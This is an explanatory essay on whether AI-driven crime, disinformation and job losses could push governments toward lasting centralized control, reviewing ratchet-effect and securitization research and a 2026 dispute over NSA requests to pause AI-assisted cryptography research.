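# Will AI-driven social disruption push governments toward centralized control?

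## What would count as a push toward centralized control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as writing, drawing, imitating a voice or finding flaws in computer programs. Its misuse, or just its very wide use, can disrupt a society by filling the news with false information, eliminating jobs faster than workers find new ones, and making fraud and hacking easier. Political scientists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about what governments would do if such harm became severe. A common worry is that leaders would take emergency powers and expand surveillance, then keep both after the danger had passed.

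Centralized control means more power for the national government, especially the executive (a president or prime minister and the agencies below them), over people, firms and information, with fewer checks on how the executive uses that power. It differs from state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which can increase without any loss of checks or rights.

### Five things that can grow in a crisis

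In *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), the sociologist Michael Mann drew a similar line between two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann illustrated the difference with Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who can have anyone's head cut off if the person is at hand but has trouble reaching people who are out of sight. A modern tax office, by contrast, can find almost anyone and take tax from their pay at source, but the politicians above it answer to voters and courts. Mann described Western democracies as despotically weak and infrastructurally strong. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came closer to being strong in both ways, though Mann thought neither mobilized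 its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

In an encyclopedia article at Econlib, the economist Robert Higgs distinguishes a government's size, which economists usually measure as spending relative to the economy, from its scope (how many matters it tries to influence) and its power to coerce. These can change years apart. The US Social Security Act of 1935 immediately enlarged the government's scope and power but took two decades to have a major effect on federal spending, so the budget alone would not have revealed the change in 1940.

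For AI-driven disruption, it helps to track five things separately:

- Spending: the money and staff that a government commits.
- Legal authority: what officials may lawfully do, whether or not they ever do it.
- Surveillance: what the government can find out about people.
- Control over companies: anything from a duty to report hacks up to the price controls, rationing and industrial takeovers that Higgs lists from the two world wars.
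- Executive freedom from checks: how far a leader can act without a legislature, a court or a regional government being able to say no.

A loss of checks on government power always counts as a push toward centralized control. Wider surveillance may count, depending on who oversees it. Higher spending alone does not count.

Two examples from 2026 show the difference between adding government capacity and loosening legal checks on government power. After a wave of data breaches, Japan announced a "cyber rescue team" of public and private experts to help companies under attack, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026). The team costs money and adds capacity but takes away no one's legal protections. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which came up for renewal in June, lets the government collect foreign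 intelligence without a warrant, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) explains. A special court approves the scope of the collection once a year, but there is no case-by-case check like the one a warrant would provide. A study of budgets could easily miss Section 702, though it would pick up the rescue team.

The separation has limits. Higgs expects growth in one dimension to lead eventually to growth in the others. Mann, too, allowed that a state with more reach makes more binding rules, which makes despotic power over individuals and marginal groups more likely. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) adds that infrastructural power can be used for despotic ends, especially in wartime. Later governments also inherit the capacity that an earlier one built for a harmless purpose.

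### From a shock to a lasting power

The worry about AI and centralized control is that a shock will occur, officials and the public will treat it as an emergency, the government will gain new powers, officials will use them, and the powers will outlast the shock. This sequence can stop at any step, and history has examples of it stopping at most of them.

People do not always see severe harm as an emergency. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) starts from a definition in which a crisis exists only when people perceive a threat that they must deal with now. In its example, many Americans were dying of AIDS in the early 1980s, but the Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died in 1985. Political scientists call it securitization when people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival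 that justifies breaking normal rules.

Leaders can also declare an emergency without a shock. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) gives the example of President Trump, who declared one in 2019 to get money for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund, when unlawful crossings were close to a 40-year low. An emergency declaration that mentions AI would therefore not be enough to show that AI had caused anything.

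The next step, the grant of powers, may need no new law. Many countries already have emergency powers, which the law gives a government only when it declares or faces an emergency. In the United States, a presidential declaration gives the president access to powers in 137 provisions of law, by Goitein's count, on subjects from agriculture to military deployment. Courts can still reject a particular use of an emergency power. When President Biden tried to cancel student debt under an emergency power, the Supreme Court held that the power allowed only smaller changes to loan terms.

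Governments can also leave their powers unused. Before 2019, US presidents issued only five declarations under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 that did not involve economic sanctions. Goitein writes that all five responded to sudden events such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. A researcher who counted only the statutes would have overstated how much presidents used them.

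The last question is whether the powers outlast the shock. The best-known claim is the ratchet effect, in which government grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. Retention is the share of the growth that stays. Legislatures try to limit it with sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Retention has to be measured by what agencies do, because a power can continue in practice after its statutory end date. Section 702 of FISA has a sunset clause, although it is not an emergency power because it does not depend on any declaration. It lapsed on June 12, 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that collection continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March and the law allows collection until a certification expires.

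Even when a government keeps a new power after a shock, the shock may not be the main reason. A post at Econlib (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that most growth of government would probably have happened without war. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet by 1996 its government was spending more than 64 percent of gross domestic product, the highest share among the seventeen rich countries in Higgs's comparison. So the useful measure is how much more a government grew, or how many more checks it lost, than it would have without the shock.

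The full sequence is less likely than any one of its steps. If, purely for illustration, each of the four steps after the shock had a 70% chance of happening, independently of the others, all four would happen about a quarter of the time. The real steps are probably not independent, because a shock frightening enough to be treated as an emergency also makes legislators more willing to grant powers. This raises the probability of the full sequence by an unknown amount.

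### Three shocks that differ

Crime, false information and job losses enter this sequence under different conditions, because they differ in speed, in how visible the harm is, and in whether there is an enemy to blame. On speed, Seabrooke and Tsingou observe in *Europe's fast- and slow-burning crises* that people who see a crisis as fast-burning typically rally resources to meet it, and political intensity is high. When people see it as slow-burning, they are mainly concerned with how to frame the issue and how social expectations are changing.

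AI-enabled crime best fits the pattern of an emergency. A hospital hack or a bank account theft happens on a particular day to a particular victim, and the perpetrator often appears to be foreign. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that 99.4 percent of the attack traffic that Japanese government agencies observed came from overseas internet addresses. An address shows where traffic came from, but it is weaker evidence of who sent it. Police and intelligence agencies already exist to deal with such attackers, and they would naturally request more access to data.

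False information mostly builds up slowly, with sudden bursts, such as a fabricated video just before an election. Boin and his co-authors list online disinformation among their examples of a "creeping crisis", a threat that develops over a long period while authorities only partly address it. It is also hard to see, because people do not notice a successful fake. People disagree about who is to blame, since the source may be a foreign government, a domestic party or a neighbour who believed the story. A government that sets out to decide what is false may also have an interest in the answer.

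Job losses are likely to be slower still, and no attacker causes them. Each layoff looks like one company's decision. The obvious remedies are benefits, retraining and taxes, so spending would probably grow first. Two arguments suggest that the effects could go further. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work, and warns that mass displacement of workers could bring unrest and political instability. Riots would be a sudden, visible shock even if the job losses behind them were gradual. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a route that involves no emergency. States have historically needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which pushed them to be responsive. If machines supplied the labour and the revenue, that pressure would weaken,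 and checks on the executive could fade.

If governments take emergency powers when harm is fast, visible and caused by an enemy, then, at least in the short run, AI-driven crime should lead to the most centralized control and AI-driven job losses to the least.

### Four positions and what they predict

Some writers hold that disruption centralizes power. Nona Mamulashvili, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, argues that emergency data measures almost never disappear, because agencies build them into budgets and routines and the public tires of objecting. Mamulashvili concedes that governments facing real danger often have little choice but to act, but objects to measures that outlast the danger. If this view is right, severe shocks should increase surveillance and weaken checks on the executive even in countries with strong courts, and most of the change should remain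 years later. Powers that end on schedule, in practice as well as on paper, would be evidence against it.

Others expect existing institutions to cope with the disruption. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* notes that courts, Congress and public opinion can all restrain a US president's use of emergency powers. If this view is right, we should see governments respond mainly with money and staff, judges strike down the worst overreach, and temporary powers lapse. Courts routinely deferring to governments, or legislatures renewing emergency powers without debate, would be evidence of a push toward centralized control.

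Some predict instead that disruption will leave states weak and firms strong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond, describes a future in which slow governments "either fragment or recede to a few core competencies" while private companies take over public goods, including security. Hammond calls this informed speculation. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) makes a more modest claim about the present, that states may hold formal authority over digital systems but lack the technical means to use it. If states are weakening in this way, their legal authority will grow while enforcement shrinks and they depend more on the firms they regulate. This could be mistaken for centralized control, because a weak state can still issue many decrees. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025)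 describes free societies as occupying a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak, and argues that AGI could push a society out on either side.

The remaining position is about what governments ought to do, and holds that more central control would be justified. Goitein explains that emergency powers exist because emergencies can go beyond what existing law can handle, and a legislature cannot always act fast enough. The Brennan Center, where Goitein directs the programme on liberty and national security, calls many US emergency powers "measured and sensible" but argues that the law lacks adequate safeguards against abuse. AI may strengthen the case for central control, because leaving people to protect themselves may not be enough when everyone has a dangerous ability. The opening essay of *AI and Leviathan* describes a world in which everyone suddenly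 owns cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing, which would be a disaster for privacy and security.

Forecasts can't settle whether that is right, but the argument depends on two factual premises. Central measures must reduce harm more than milder ones would, and the extra powers must end when they are no longer needed. If a country centralized control and still suffered as much fraud as its neighbours, that would be evidence against the argument.

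## Why a crisis might enlarge government for good

The idea that emergency powers outlast emergencies owes most to Robert Higgs, whose *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) traces the growth of the US government from the late nineteenth century to the late twentieth. The book describes this pattern, the ratchet effect, and tries to explain it. The pattern could exist even if Higgs's explanation is wrong, so it helps to consider the two separately.

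### Five stages

Higgs drew the ratchet as a line on a graph, with time running across and the size of government running up. Tejera, Veron and Futerman (2020), in *The "Ratchet Effect" in the Growth of Government*, divide the line into five stages:

1. Normal growth: before the crisis, government is already growing at a steady rate.
2. Expansion: the crisis begins, and government suddenly grows much faster.
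3. Maturity: government stays near its enlarged size while the emergency lasts.
4. Retrenchment: the crisis ends and government shrinks, but it stops short of its old path.
5. A new and higher path: growth resumes at the old rate from a higher starting point.

The "old path" in stage four extends government's earlier growth into the years after the crisis, as though the crisis had never happened. Higgs claimed that American government in the twentieth century usually stayed above both this path and its size on the eve of the crisis. The diagram shows growth resuming at exactly its old rate, so the gap between government's actual size and the old path never closes. In practice, government might grow more slowly for a while and drift back to its old path. Researchers would then find a ratchet if they stopped measuring ten years after the crisis, but not if they continued for thirty.

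### What stops government from shrinking back

When a crisis begins, people want the government to act, and giving orders is often the quickest way. People are also slow to object to orders because much of the cost is hidden. A government that drafts soldiers or caps rents doesn't pay the full cost. Conscripts and landlords bear the rest, and their losses don't appear in any budget. The same would be true of an order requiring AI companies to keep records of what their users do.

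The new programmes soon have defenders. According to Tejera and colleagues' summary of the book, these include unions, business associations, lobbyists and the officials who run the programmes. Taxes that rose during the crisis tend to stay up, which gives the government the money to keep the programmes going. Higgs notes in *Government Growth* that New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War.

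Courts can also preserve an emergency power, because once judges have upheld a measure in wartime, government lawyers can cite the ruling in peacetime. A sunset clause does little to prevent this, since it ends the statute but leaves the precedent in place.

Higgs gave most weight to changed beliefs. Many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 came out of fifteen years of depression and war convinced that government should do much more. One result was the Employment Act of 1946, in which the federal government committed itself to managing the national economy. But the public also had to be receptive beforehand. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs writes that the ratchet has operated fully in the United States only since the Progressive Era, the reform period around the start of the twentieth century. The theory therefore does not predict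 that every crisis will enlarge government for good, because the effect depends heavily on what people already think government is for.

### The taxes people will tolerate

A quarter of a century before Higgs, the British economists Peacock and Wiseman described a similar pattern in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). They started from the propositions that governments like to spend, that citizens do not like to pay more tax, and that governments have to take some account of what citizens want. In quiet times, people's idea of a reasonable tax rate hardly changes, and this limits public spending, even spending that the same people want.

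A major war lifts this limit. People accept taxes they would once have refused, and they go on paying them in peacetime. The government can then afford programmes it had wanted before the war but had not dared to fund. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect. They also described an "inspection effect", in which war exposes problems that governments and citizens had overlooked. For example, bombing in the Second World War forced the British state to replace voluntary hospital services, and the National Health Service grew out of that.

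The displacement effect can occur without anyone hiding costs or stretching the law. Voters may know what they are paying and think it worthwhile, so a budget that stays higher after a crisis is weaker evidence of centralized control than a wartime court ruling that removes a check on the executive. But Peacock and Wiseman also found a "concentration process," in which local authorities did not share fully in the growth of public spending, mainly because central government took on new functions during the world wars, especially the second.

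Peacock and Wiseman's figures show British government spending rising from 9 percent of national product in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955, mostly in jumps. In *War-Related and Defense Expenditures* (1961), they checked whether the lasting costs of war explained the rise by subtracting debt interest, war pensions, war damage compensation and all peacetime defence spending. The remainder still rose at each world war, but it also rose between them, from about 8.5 percent of national product in 1910 to 10 percent in 1920, 16 percent in 1938 and 26 percent in 1950. The Second World War looks like a case of displacement, but civilian spending rose less over the decade of the First than in the peace that followed.

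### How much of the growth belongs to the crisis

Suppose a government spends 20 percent of national income before a crisis, 40 percent at its height and 25 percent afterward. Spending rose by 20 percentage points and 5 of them remain, so retention is 5/20, or 25 percent.

Now suppose that spending had been rising for years and would have reached 24 percent by then without any crisis. The crisis then accounts for only 1 of the 5 points, and retention falls to 1/20, or 5 percent. If spending would have reached 26 percent, the crisis left government smaller than it would otherwise have been. The observed numbers are the same in all three cases. The only difference is what spending would have been without the crisis, which nobody observed and the researcher has to estimate.

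We can use the spending table in Higgs's *Government Growth* to test whether a crisis enlarges government for good. Swedish government spending was 10.9 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1920, 16.5 percent in 1937 and 31.0 percent in 1960. If the share had kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year as it did in 1920–37, it would have reached about 24 percent in 1960, so something after 1937 added 7 points. If it had instead kept growing by the same proportion each year, it would have reached about 29 percent, leaving only 2 points to explain.

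In the same table, Britain went from 26.2 to 30.0 to 32.2 percent. A straight line through the first two figures would have reached about 35. By this method, neutral Sweden shows a ratchet after the Second World War but Britain, which fought for six years, does not. That is hard to believe, and the trend is probably at fault, because the years from 1920 to 1937 included both the aftermath of one war and the Depression and so were not a period of normal growth.

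How much of a crisis increase seems permanent also depends on when it is measured. Peacock and Wiseman (1961), in *The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income*, estimate that British spending rose from 11 percent of national product in 1792 to 29 percent in 1814, near the end of the Napoleonic Wars. In 1822 it was still 19 percent, so 44 percent of the wartime increase remained. By 1841 it was back to 11 percent. Peacock and Wiseman credit governments that worked to prevent a permanent increase, at a time when almost everyone in politics agreed that the state should spend as little as possible. Even so, spending on purposes other than defence and debt kept some of its wartime increase.

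### What formal tests find

One kind of test measures how long a shock to spending lasts. In the simplest version, this year's spending share equals a constant plus a fraction of last year's share plus a shock. If the fraction is 1, the shock lasts forever. If it is 0.9, half of the shock is gone within seven years. *Persistence in Government Spending Fluctuations* (Goff, 1998) found that temporary shocks in the United States between 1889 and 1995 had very persistent effects, and that persistence increased during the twentieth century. Goff took this as support for the displacement effect.

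But a sudden cut in spending would persist just as long. Durevall and Henrekson (2010) point out in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure* that persistence can explain growth only if upward shocks are larger or more frequent than downward ones. Goff's models did not test for this difference.

Other researchers look for dates when the pattern of public spending changed. *Measuring the Effect of Structural Change on Long-Term Public Expenditure Growth* fits the same equation to US data for 1929–45 and 1946–81 and reports a significant difference between the two periods. *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis* (Henry and Olekalns, 2010) estimates the break dates from British data since 1836 and finds four. Two coincided with major social upheavals, as the hypothesis predicts, but the other two need another explanation.

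A larger group of tests concerns recessions. The question is whether government's share of the economy rises more in bad years than it falls in good ones. Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2001), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, studied this in the rich countries of the OECD from 1975 to 1998. Leaving out the random error, their model can be written as:

Δg = α₀ + α₁ × (growth above average) + α₂ × (growth below average) + λ × (last year's g)

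Here g is government spending as a share of GDP, and Δg is its change over the year. Growth above average is positive in good years and zero in bad ones, while growth below average is negative in bad years and zero in good ones. If α₁ and α₂ are equal, a good year reverses the effect of an equally bad one. Suppose instead that α₂ is −0.5 and α₁ is −0.25. A year with growth 4 points below average then raises the spending share by 2 points, while a year with growth 4 points above average lowers it by only 1, so a full cycle leaves the share 1 point higher. If λ, in the last term, is negative, a high share in one year slows the share's rise in the next, and the total increase levels off. Hercowitz and Strawczynski estimated that it levelled off at about 2 percent of GDP. They found a ratchet, but it was small compared with the rise of 30 points or more that many of these countries saw over the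 century.

Tejera and colleagues applied the same model to Argentina for 1961–2009 and found no ratchet. In the 2002 crisis, GDP fell by 10.9 percent and government spending fell much faster, dropping from about 31 to 25 percent of GDP. A government that cannot borrow or collect taxes may be unable to expand in a crisis, even if the public demands it.

The longest series comes from Durevall and Henrekson, who studied Sweden from 1800 to 2006 and Britain from 1830 to 2006. They first plotted each country's spending share against its previous peak, reasoning that a displacement effect requires at least some sharp rises without matching falls. Both countries had such a rise around the First World War. After the Second World War, displacement appears in Britain only if one ignores the underlying trend, and in Sweden the steady expansion of the 1950s and 1960s obscures any displacement. Sweden's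 spending share peaked again during the economic crises of 1982 and 1993, and fell afterwards both times.

Durevall and Henrekson then tested for a difference between good and bad years. Sweden showed no significant difference in any period. Britain showed one between the wars, though the sample was very small, and the evidence for one was stronger from 1948 to 2006. The postwar difference could account for about 70 percent of the growth in Britain's spending share between 1948 and 1984. But it came from spending that rose quickly in good times, whereas a ratchet requires recessions to raise spending permanently. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general explanation for the growth of government.

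*Crises and Government* (Young and Bologna, 2016) covered more countries (70 of them, from 1966 to 2010) and looked at the scope of government as well as its size. It compared countries five and ten years after economic crises. Most of the effects were statistically insignificant, and inflation and currency crises tended to reduce regulation. A large and regular ratchet should have been visible in a sample of that size, though insignificant results do not prove that crises had no effect.

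The evidence that crises enlarge government for good comes mostly from the world wars, and the evidence against mostly from recessions and financial crises. If AI caused heavy job losses, the studies of economic crises would be more relevant, and they suggest a modest lasting effect on spending. They are much less informative about AI-enabled crime, because a government could respond to a wave of hacking with new powers to search and monitor, which would barely change its spending as a share of GDP.

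### Cowen, Samuels and Higgs's reply

Tyler Cowen cites more than Sweden to support his objection that long-run trends explain most of the growth of government. He notes that many Western governments were already expanding before 1914, and that many grew substantially in the 1970s, after a decade of prosperity and relative calm.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who quoted this objection on Econlib, had found it devastating for years before he checked the Swedish budget. During the Second World War, the government's share of the economy rose by 25 percentage points in Sweden and 35 in the United States, so Sweden is a poor example of a country without a crisis. Cowen replied in the comments that the figures weakened Higgs's case further, because spending had soared and then returned to its long-run trend. Caplan thought that the trend had become steeper in the 1930s and that spending had not fallen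 all the way back after the war. One reader asked how to decide where the steeper trend line should start, and nobody in the thread had a good answer.

A long-term trend of government growth also needs an explanation. The usual one is Wagner's law, which holds that government takes a growing share of income as a country gets richer. Durevall and Henrekson found that the law fits Sweden and Britain only from about 1860 to the 1970s. Before then, government's share mostly fell as incomes rose. In recent decades, the law fits only if researchers adjust for the numbers of children and old people. Researchers therefore can't isolate the effect of crises simply by subtracting the effect of a steady force.

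Higgs goes further and denies that trends and crises can be separated. He argues that a crisis changes the conditions for later growth, and that the long run is "nothing more than a series of short runs". If he is right, subtracting the trend removes part of the effect the test is meant to detect. This is a fair point, but it also weakens his own case, because it leaves no clear way to say how much smaller government would have been without the crises.

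Higgs's main reply, on the Independent Institute page, is that critics have treated his theory of government as if it were only about the budget. Spending doesn't measure the scope of government or its power to coerce, and no time series would show how wartime service changes the people who do it. Higgs cites a biography of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945, in which Godfrey Hodgson writes that wartime service gave a generation of ambitious Americans "a taste for power, as opposed to business success". They went back to their law offices and classrooms with contacts and attitudes that influenced foreign policy for decades.

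That is probably true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Almost any crisis leaves some attitude or friendship behind, and a historian who expects a legacy will usually find one. We can still test the claim by counting things other than money, such as emergency statutes still in force ten years later, warrantless searches, or wartime rulings that courts still follow.

Warren Samuels, an economist who wrote about law and economic power, questioned the concept of intervention itself. He argued that Higgs's account neglects other explanations and depends on a particular ideological view of law and the economy, one that misjudges how far economic command and control already extends. For example, Higgs might count a law that stops employers from suing strikers as growth in government, but the older rule also relied on the state, because courts enforced the employers' claims. On that view,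 the law changed whom the government protects but did not obviously enlarge the government. This objection is serious for any count of economic regulations. It is weaker against a claim about checks on the executive, because whether police need a judge's permission to read someone's messages does not depend on a theory of the free market.

Higgs's followers have mostly responded with new cases. Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, introduce four papers from a symposium in *The Independent Review*:

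- Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that the US nuclear arsenal grew out of compounded crises, first Nazi Germany and then a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. They use ideology to explain why the arsenal later shrank.
- Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm extend the model to two countries, the United States and China, where each government's expansion is a crisis for the other. Neither gets the calm period in which retrenchment would normally happen.
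- Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March write about Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines, and find that federal funding for production continued after the emergency had ended.
- Mikayla Novak looks at how people who gained from a crisis combine moral arguments with self-interest to keep what they won.

The two-country model is the most useful addition for thinking about AI, because governments that fear each other's hackers could keep expanding their powers without any new attack. But the papers are mainly theory and case studies by writers who already find the ratchet idea persuasive, so they cannot show how often a crisis passes without permanently enlarging government.

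Hall and Yonk's figures on public employment also fit big government better than centralized control. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. State and local governments, whose workers a president does not command, added almost 16 million jobs between 1955 and 2024.

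## How a problem comes to be treated as an emergency

Securitization theory is about how people come to treat an issue as a crisis, whereas the ratchet theory starts with a crisis that has already begun. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and political scientists call their approach the Copenhagen School.

### The four elements

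In the book's scheme, a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, claims that something is in mortal danger. This may be the state, the economy, a people's way of life or a natural habitat. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can justify an extraordinary measure, one that normal political rules would not have allowed, such as detention without trial. Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025) lists the areas of life in which the book covers such claims: military, environmental, economic, societal and political.

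Buzan and his co-authors regard a security claim as an act as well as a description. E-IR, a website about international relations, quotes their comparison with betting, promising and naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. The claim is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it.

The theory applies whether or not the danger is real, so knowing how much harm AI causes would not be enough to predict how governments will respond.

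The book defines success inconsistently. In one passage, the claim only has to win enough support that leaders could justify emergency measures, even if they take none. In another, success includes taking emergency action and breaking rules. A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, is closer to the lower standard because it requires only a shared understanding that makes it possible to call for exceptional measures. By that standard, a government could securitize AI without gaining any power.

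### What makes acceptance likelier

Buzan and his co-authors name three conditions that help convince an audience that a problem is an emergency. The claim should follow a familiar pattern, with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker should hold a position that the audience respects. The threat should involve things people already associate with danger, such as tanks on a border or polluted water. An intelligence chief who warns of foreign hackers can meet all three conditions. An economist who warns of gradual job losses would have trouble meeting the first, because such losses have no obvious point of no return.

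Some threats are so widely accepted that officials no longer have to argue that they are urgent. According to the book, the word "dikes" is enough to convey urgency in the Netherlands, because the Dutch agreed long ago that flooding threatens their survival. Cyberattacks may be gaining a similar status in countries such as Japan, which presented its 2026 cybersecurity measures as an emergency package.

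An open letter from March 2023 failed to get advanced AI treated as an emergency. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The letter warned of losing control of civilization, and famous AI researchers signed it. The companies continued training, and no government imposed a moratorium. Many readers may have believed in the danger, but the people who could have ordered a halt did not accept that it justified one.

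Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which an issue moves from emergency mode back to ordinary politics, where people can bargain, sue and vote over it. The Copenhagen School generally prefers this, since it sees security politics as a failure of normal politics. Rita Floyd disagrees. *The Morality of Security* (2019) argues that a government may justifiably securitize a threat if the threat is real, the measures would do more good than harm, and they have a reasonable chance of working. Floyd adds that the government must desecuritize when the threat is over. Even then, the emergency powers may remain, because legislators who stop worrying about a threat may also forget the statute they passed to deal with it.

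### Persuasion and routine

The audience is the vaguest part of the 1998 scheme, because the book does not specify who belongs to it or how a researcher could tell that it has accepted a claim. Thierry Balzacq tried to address this in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), which treats securitization as strategic persuasion. Speakers choose their words and timing to suit particular listeners, so a speech that fails one year may succeed the next if there has been a bombing in between. Balzacq also separates moral support, such as public agreement, from formal support, such as a vote in parliament, and a leader can have one without the other. He adds that some dangers cause harm whatever anyone says about them. If an AI-enabled attack shut down a hospital's computers, patients would be at risk before any minister spoke, and the attack would change what the public was willing to accept.

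Stritzel finds two ideas in the original theory that do not fit together well. In one, the words themselves turn an issue into a security matter. In the other, the outcome depends on the speaker, the audience and the circumstances, and the more it depends on them, the less effect the words themselves have.

Didier Bigo shifted the focus further from speeches. In *Security and Immigration* (2002), he argued that police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts make migration a security problem largely through daily work, without anyone having to claim that the nation's survival is at stake. They sort people by risk, build databases, exchange files, and compete for budgets and for the authority to define what is dangerous. Croft's *European non traditional security theory* treats the work of Bigo and Jef Huysmans as a separate approach, "insecuritization theory".

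The US programme Total Information Awareness fits both accounts. In 2002, a Pentagon research agency began developing software to find terrorists by searching records such as purchases and travel. Congress ended the funding in 2003 after a public outcry. In the Copenhagen account, the attempt failed because the audience refused the measure. But intelligence agencies continued to develop some of the tools, and a researcher who studied only the speeches and the vote would have missed this. If Bigo is right, governments could use AI to expand surveillance without a sudden shock or a declared emergency.

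### Why computer security lends itself to disaster claims

Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum applied the theory to computers in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). They noticed that networks connect almost everything, so a speaker can trace a chain of failures from one damaged system to hospitals without power, empty cash machines and a paralysed army. They called this hypersecuritization. No disaster on that scale had happened, so speakers borrowed images from other events, as in "electronic Pearl Harbor". Pointing this out does not refute the scenario, because the speaker can always reply that waiting for proof would be fatal.

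Officials also connect the remote disaster to familiar experiences like a virus on a home computer. This makes the disaster easier to believe. It also makes careless users part of the threat, which gives the government a reason to take an interest in ordinary people's computers.

Hansen and Nissenbaum's third observation is that few people can check a claim about a flaw in a computer system, so most have to defer to specialists. They used "technification" to mean presenting an issue as politically neutral and as a technical matter that only experts can judge. But a decision about who may read whose messages is political, even if explaining it requires mathematics.

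In 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial, floods of junk traffic overwhelmed the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers. Some officials and journalists called it a war. That language brought help from NATO experts, but NATO did not invoke its mutual defence clause or respond militarily.

With AI, many of the best-informed experts work for a handful of companies, and the government may have to defer to them too.

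### Studies of AI as a security issue

Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological weakness and newer tension with the United States make the message persuasive. Much of this effort goes into building AI faster. Treating AI as a security matter can therefore lead a government to direct companies more without slowing the technology down.

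In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), Nathan Sears examined why powerful states so often fail to act together against threats to humanity as a whole, among which he counted AI. After the Second World War, for example, they failed to put atomic energy under international control. He argued that leaders who see an issue in terms of national survival worry more about a rival's gain than about the common danger. If he is right, a warning that China might steal an American discovery should move Washington to act faster than a warning that AI endangers everyone.

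### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in any reasonable time. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency.

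Two claims followed, one in private and one in public.

| | Private request | Public warning of December 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The NSA | The NSA and two other federal agencies |
| Threatened object | Encryption, and national security with it | Encryption that protects sensitive information |
| Audience | A few AI companies | Government contractors and industry |
| Measure | Pause AI-powered cryptography research | Switch to newer encryption sooner |

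The public measure was not extraordinary. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes advice to list vulnerable systems and replace them. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice.

The private request is harder to establish. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *New York Times* story in which unnamed sources said the NSA had asked the two companies to stop this research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, cites sources who said that both companies and Google had paused such work, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on December 8 that the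 agency was disputing the story.

In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). They did not announce a pause. They also cited an article in which Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

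Goldwasser's article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) welcomed closer coordination with national security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous findings. Goldwasser objected to slowing discovery itself, because no one can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. She accepted that encryption needs protecting but rejected one way of protecting it. The 1998 scheme does not describe this response well because it treats acceptance as a single act.

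Other members of the potential audience were similarly divided. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make decisions about such sensitive work. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts insisted controls would damage national security. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on finding flaws could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

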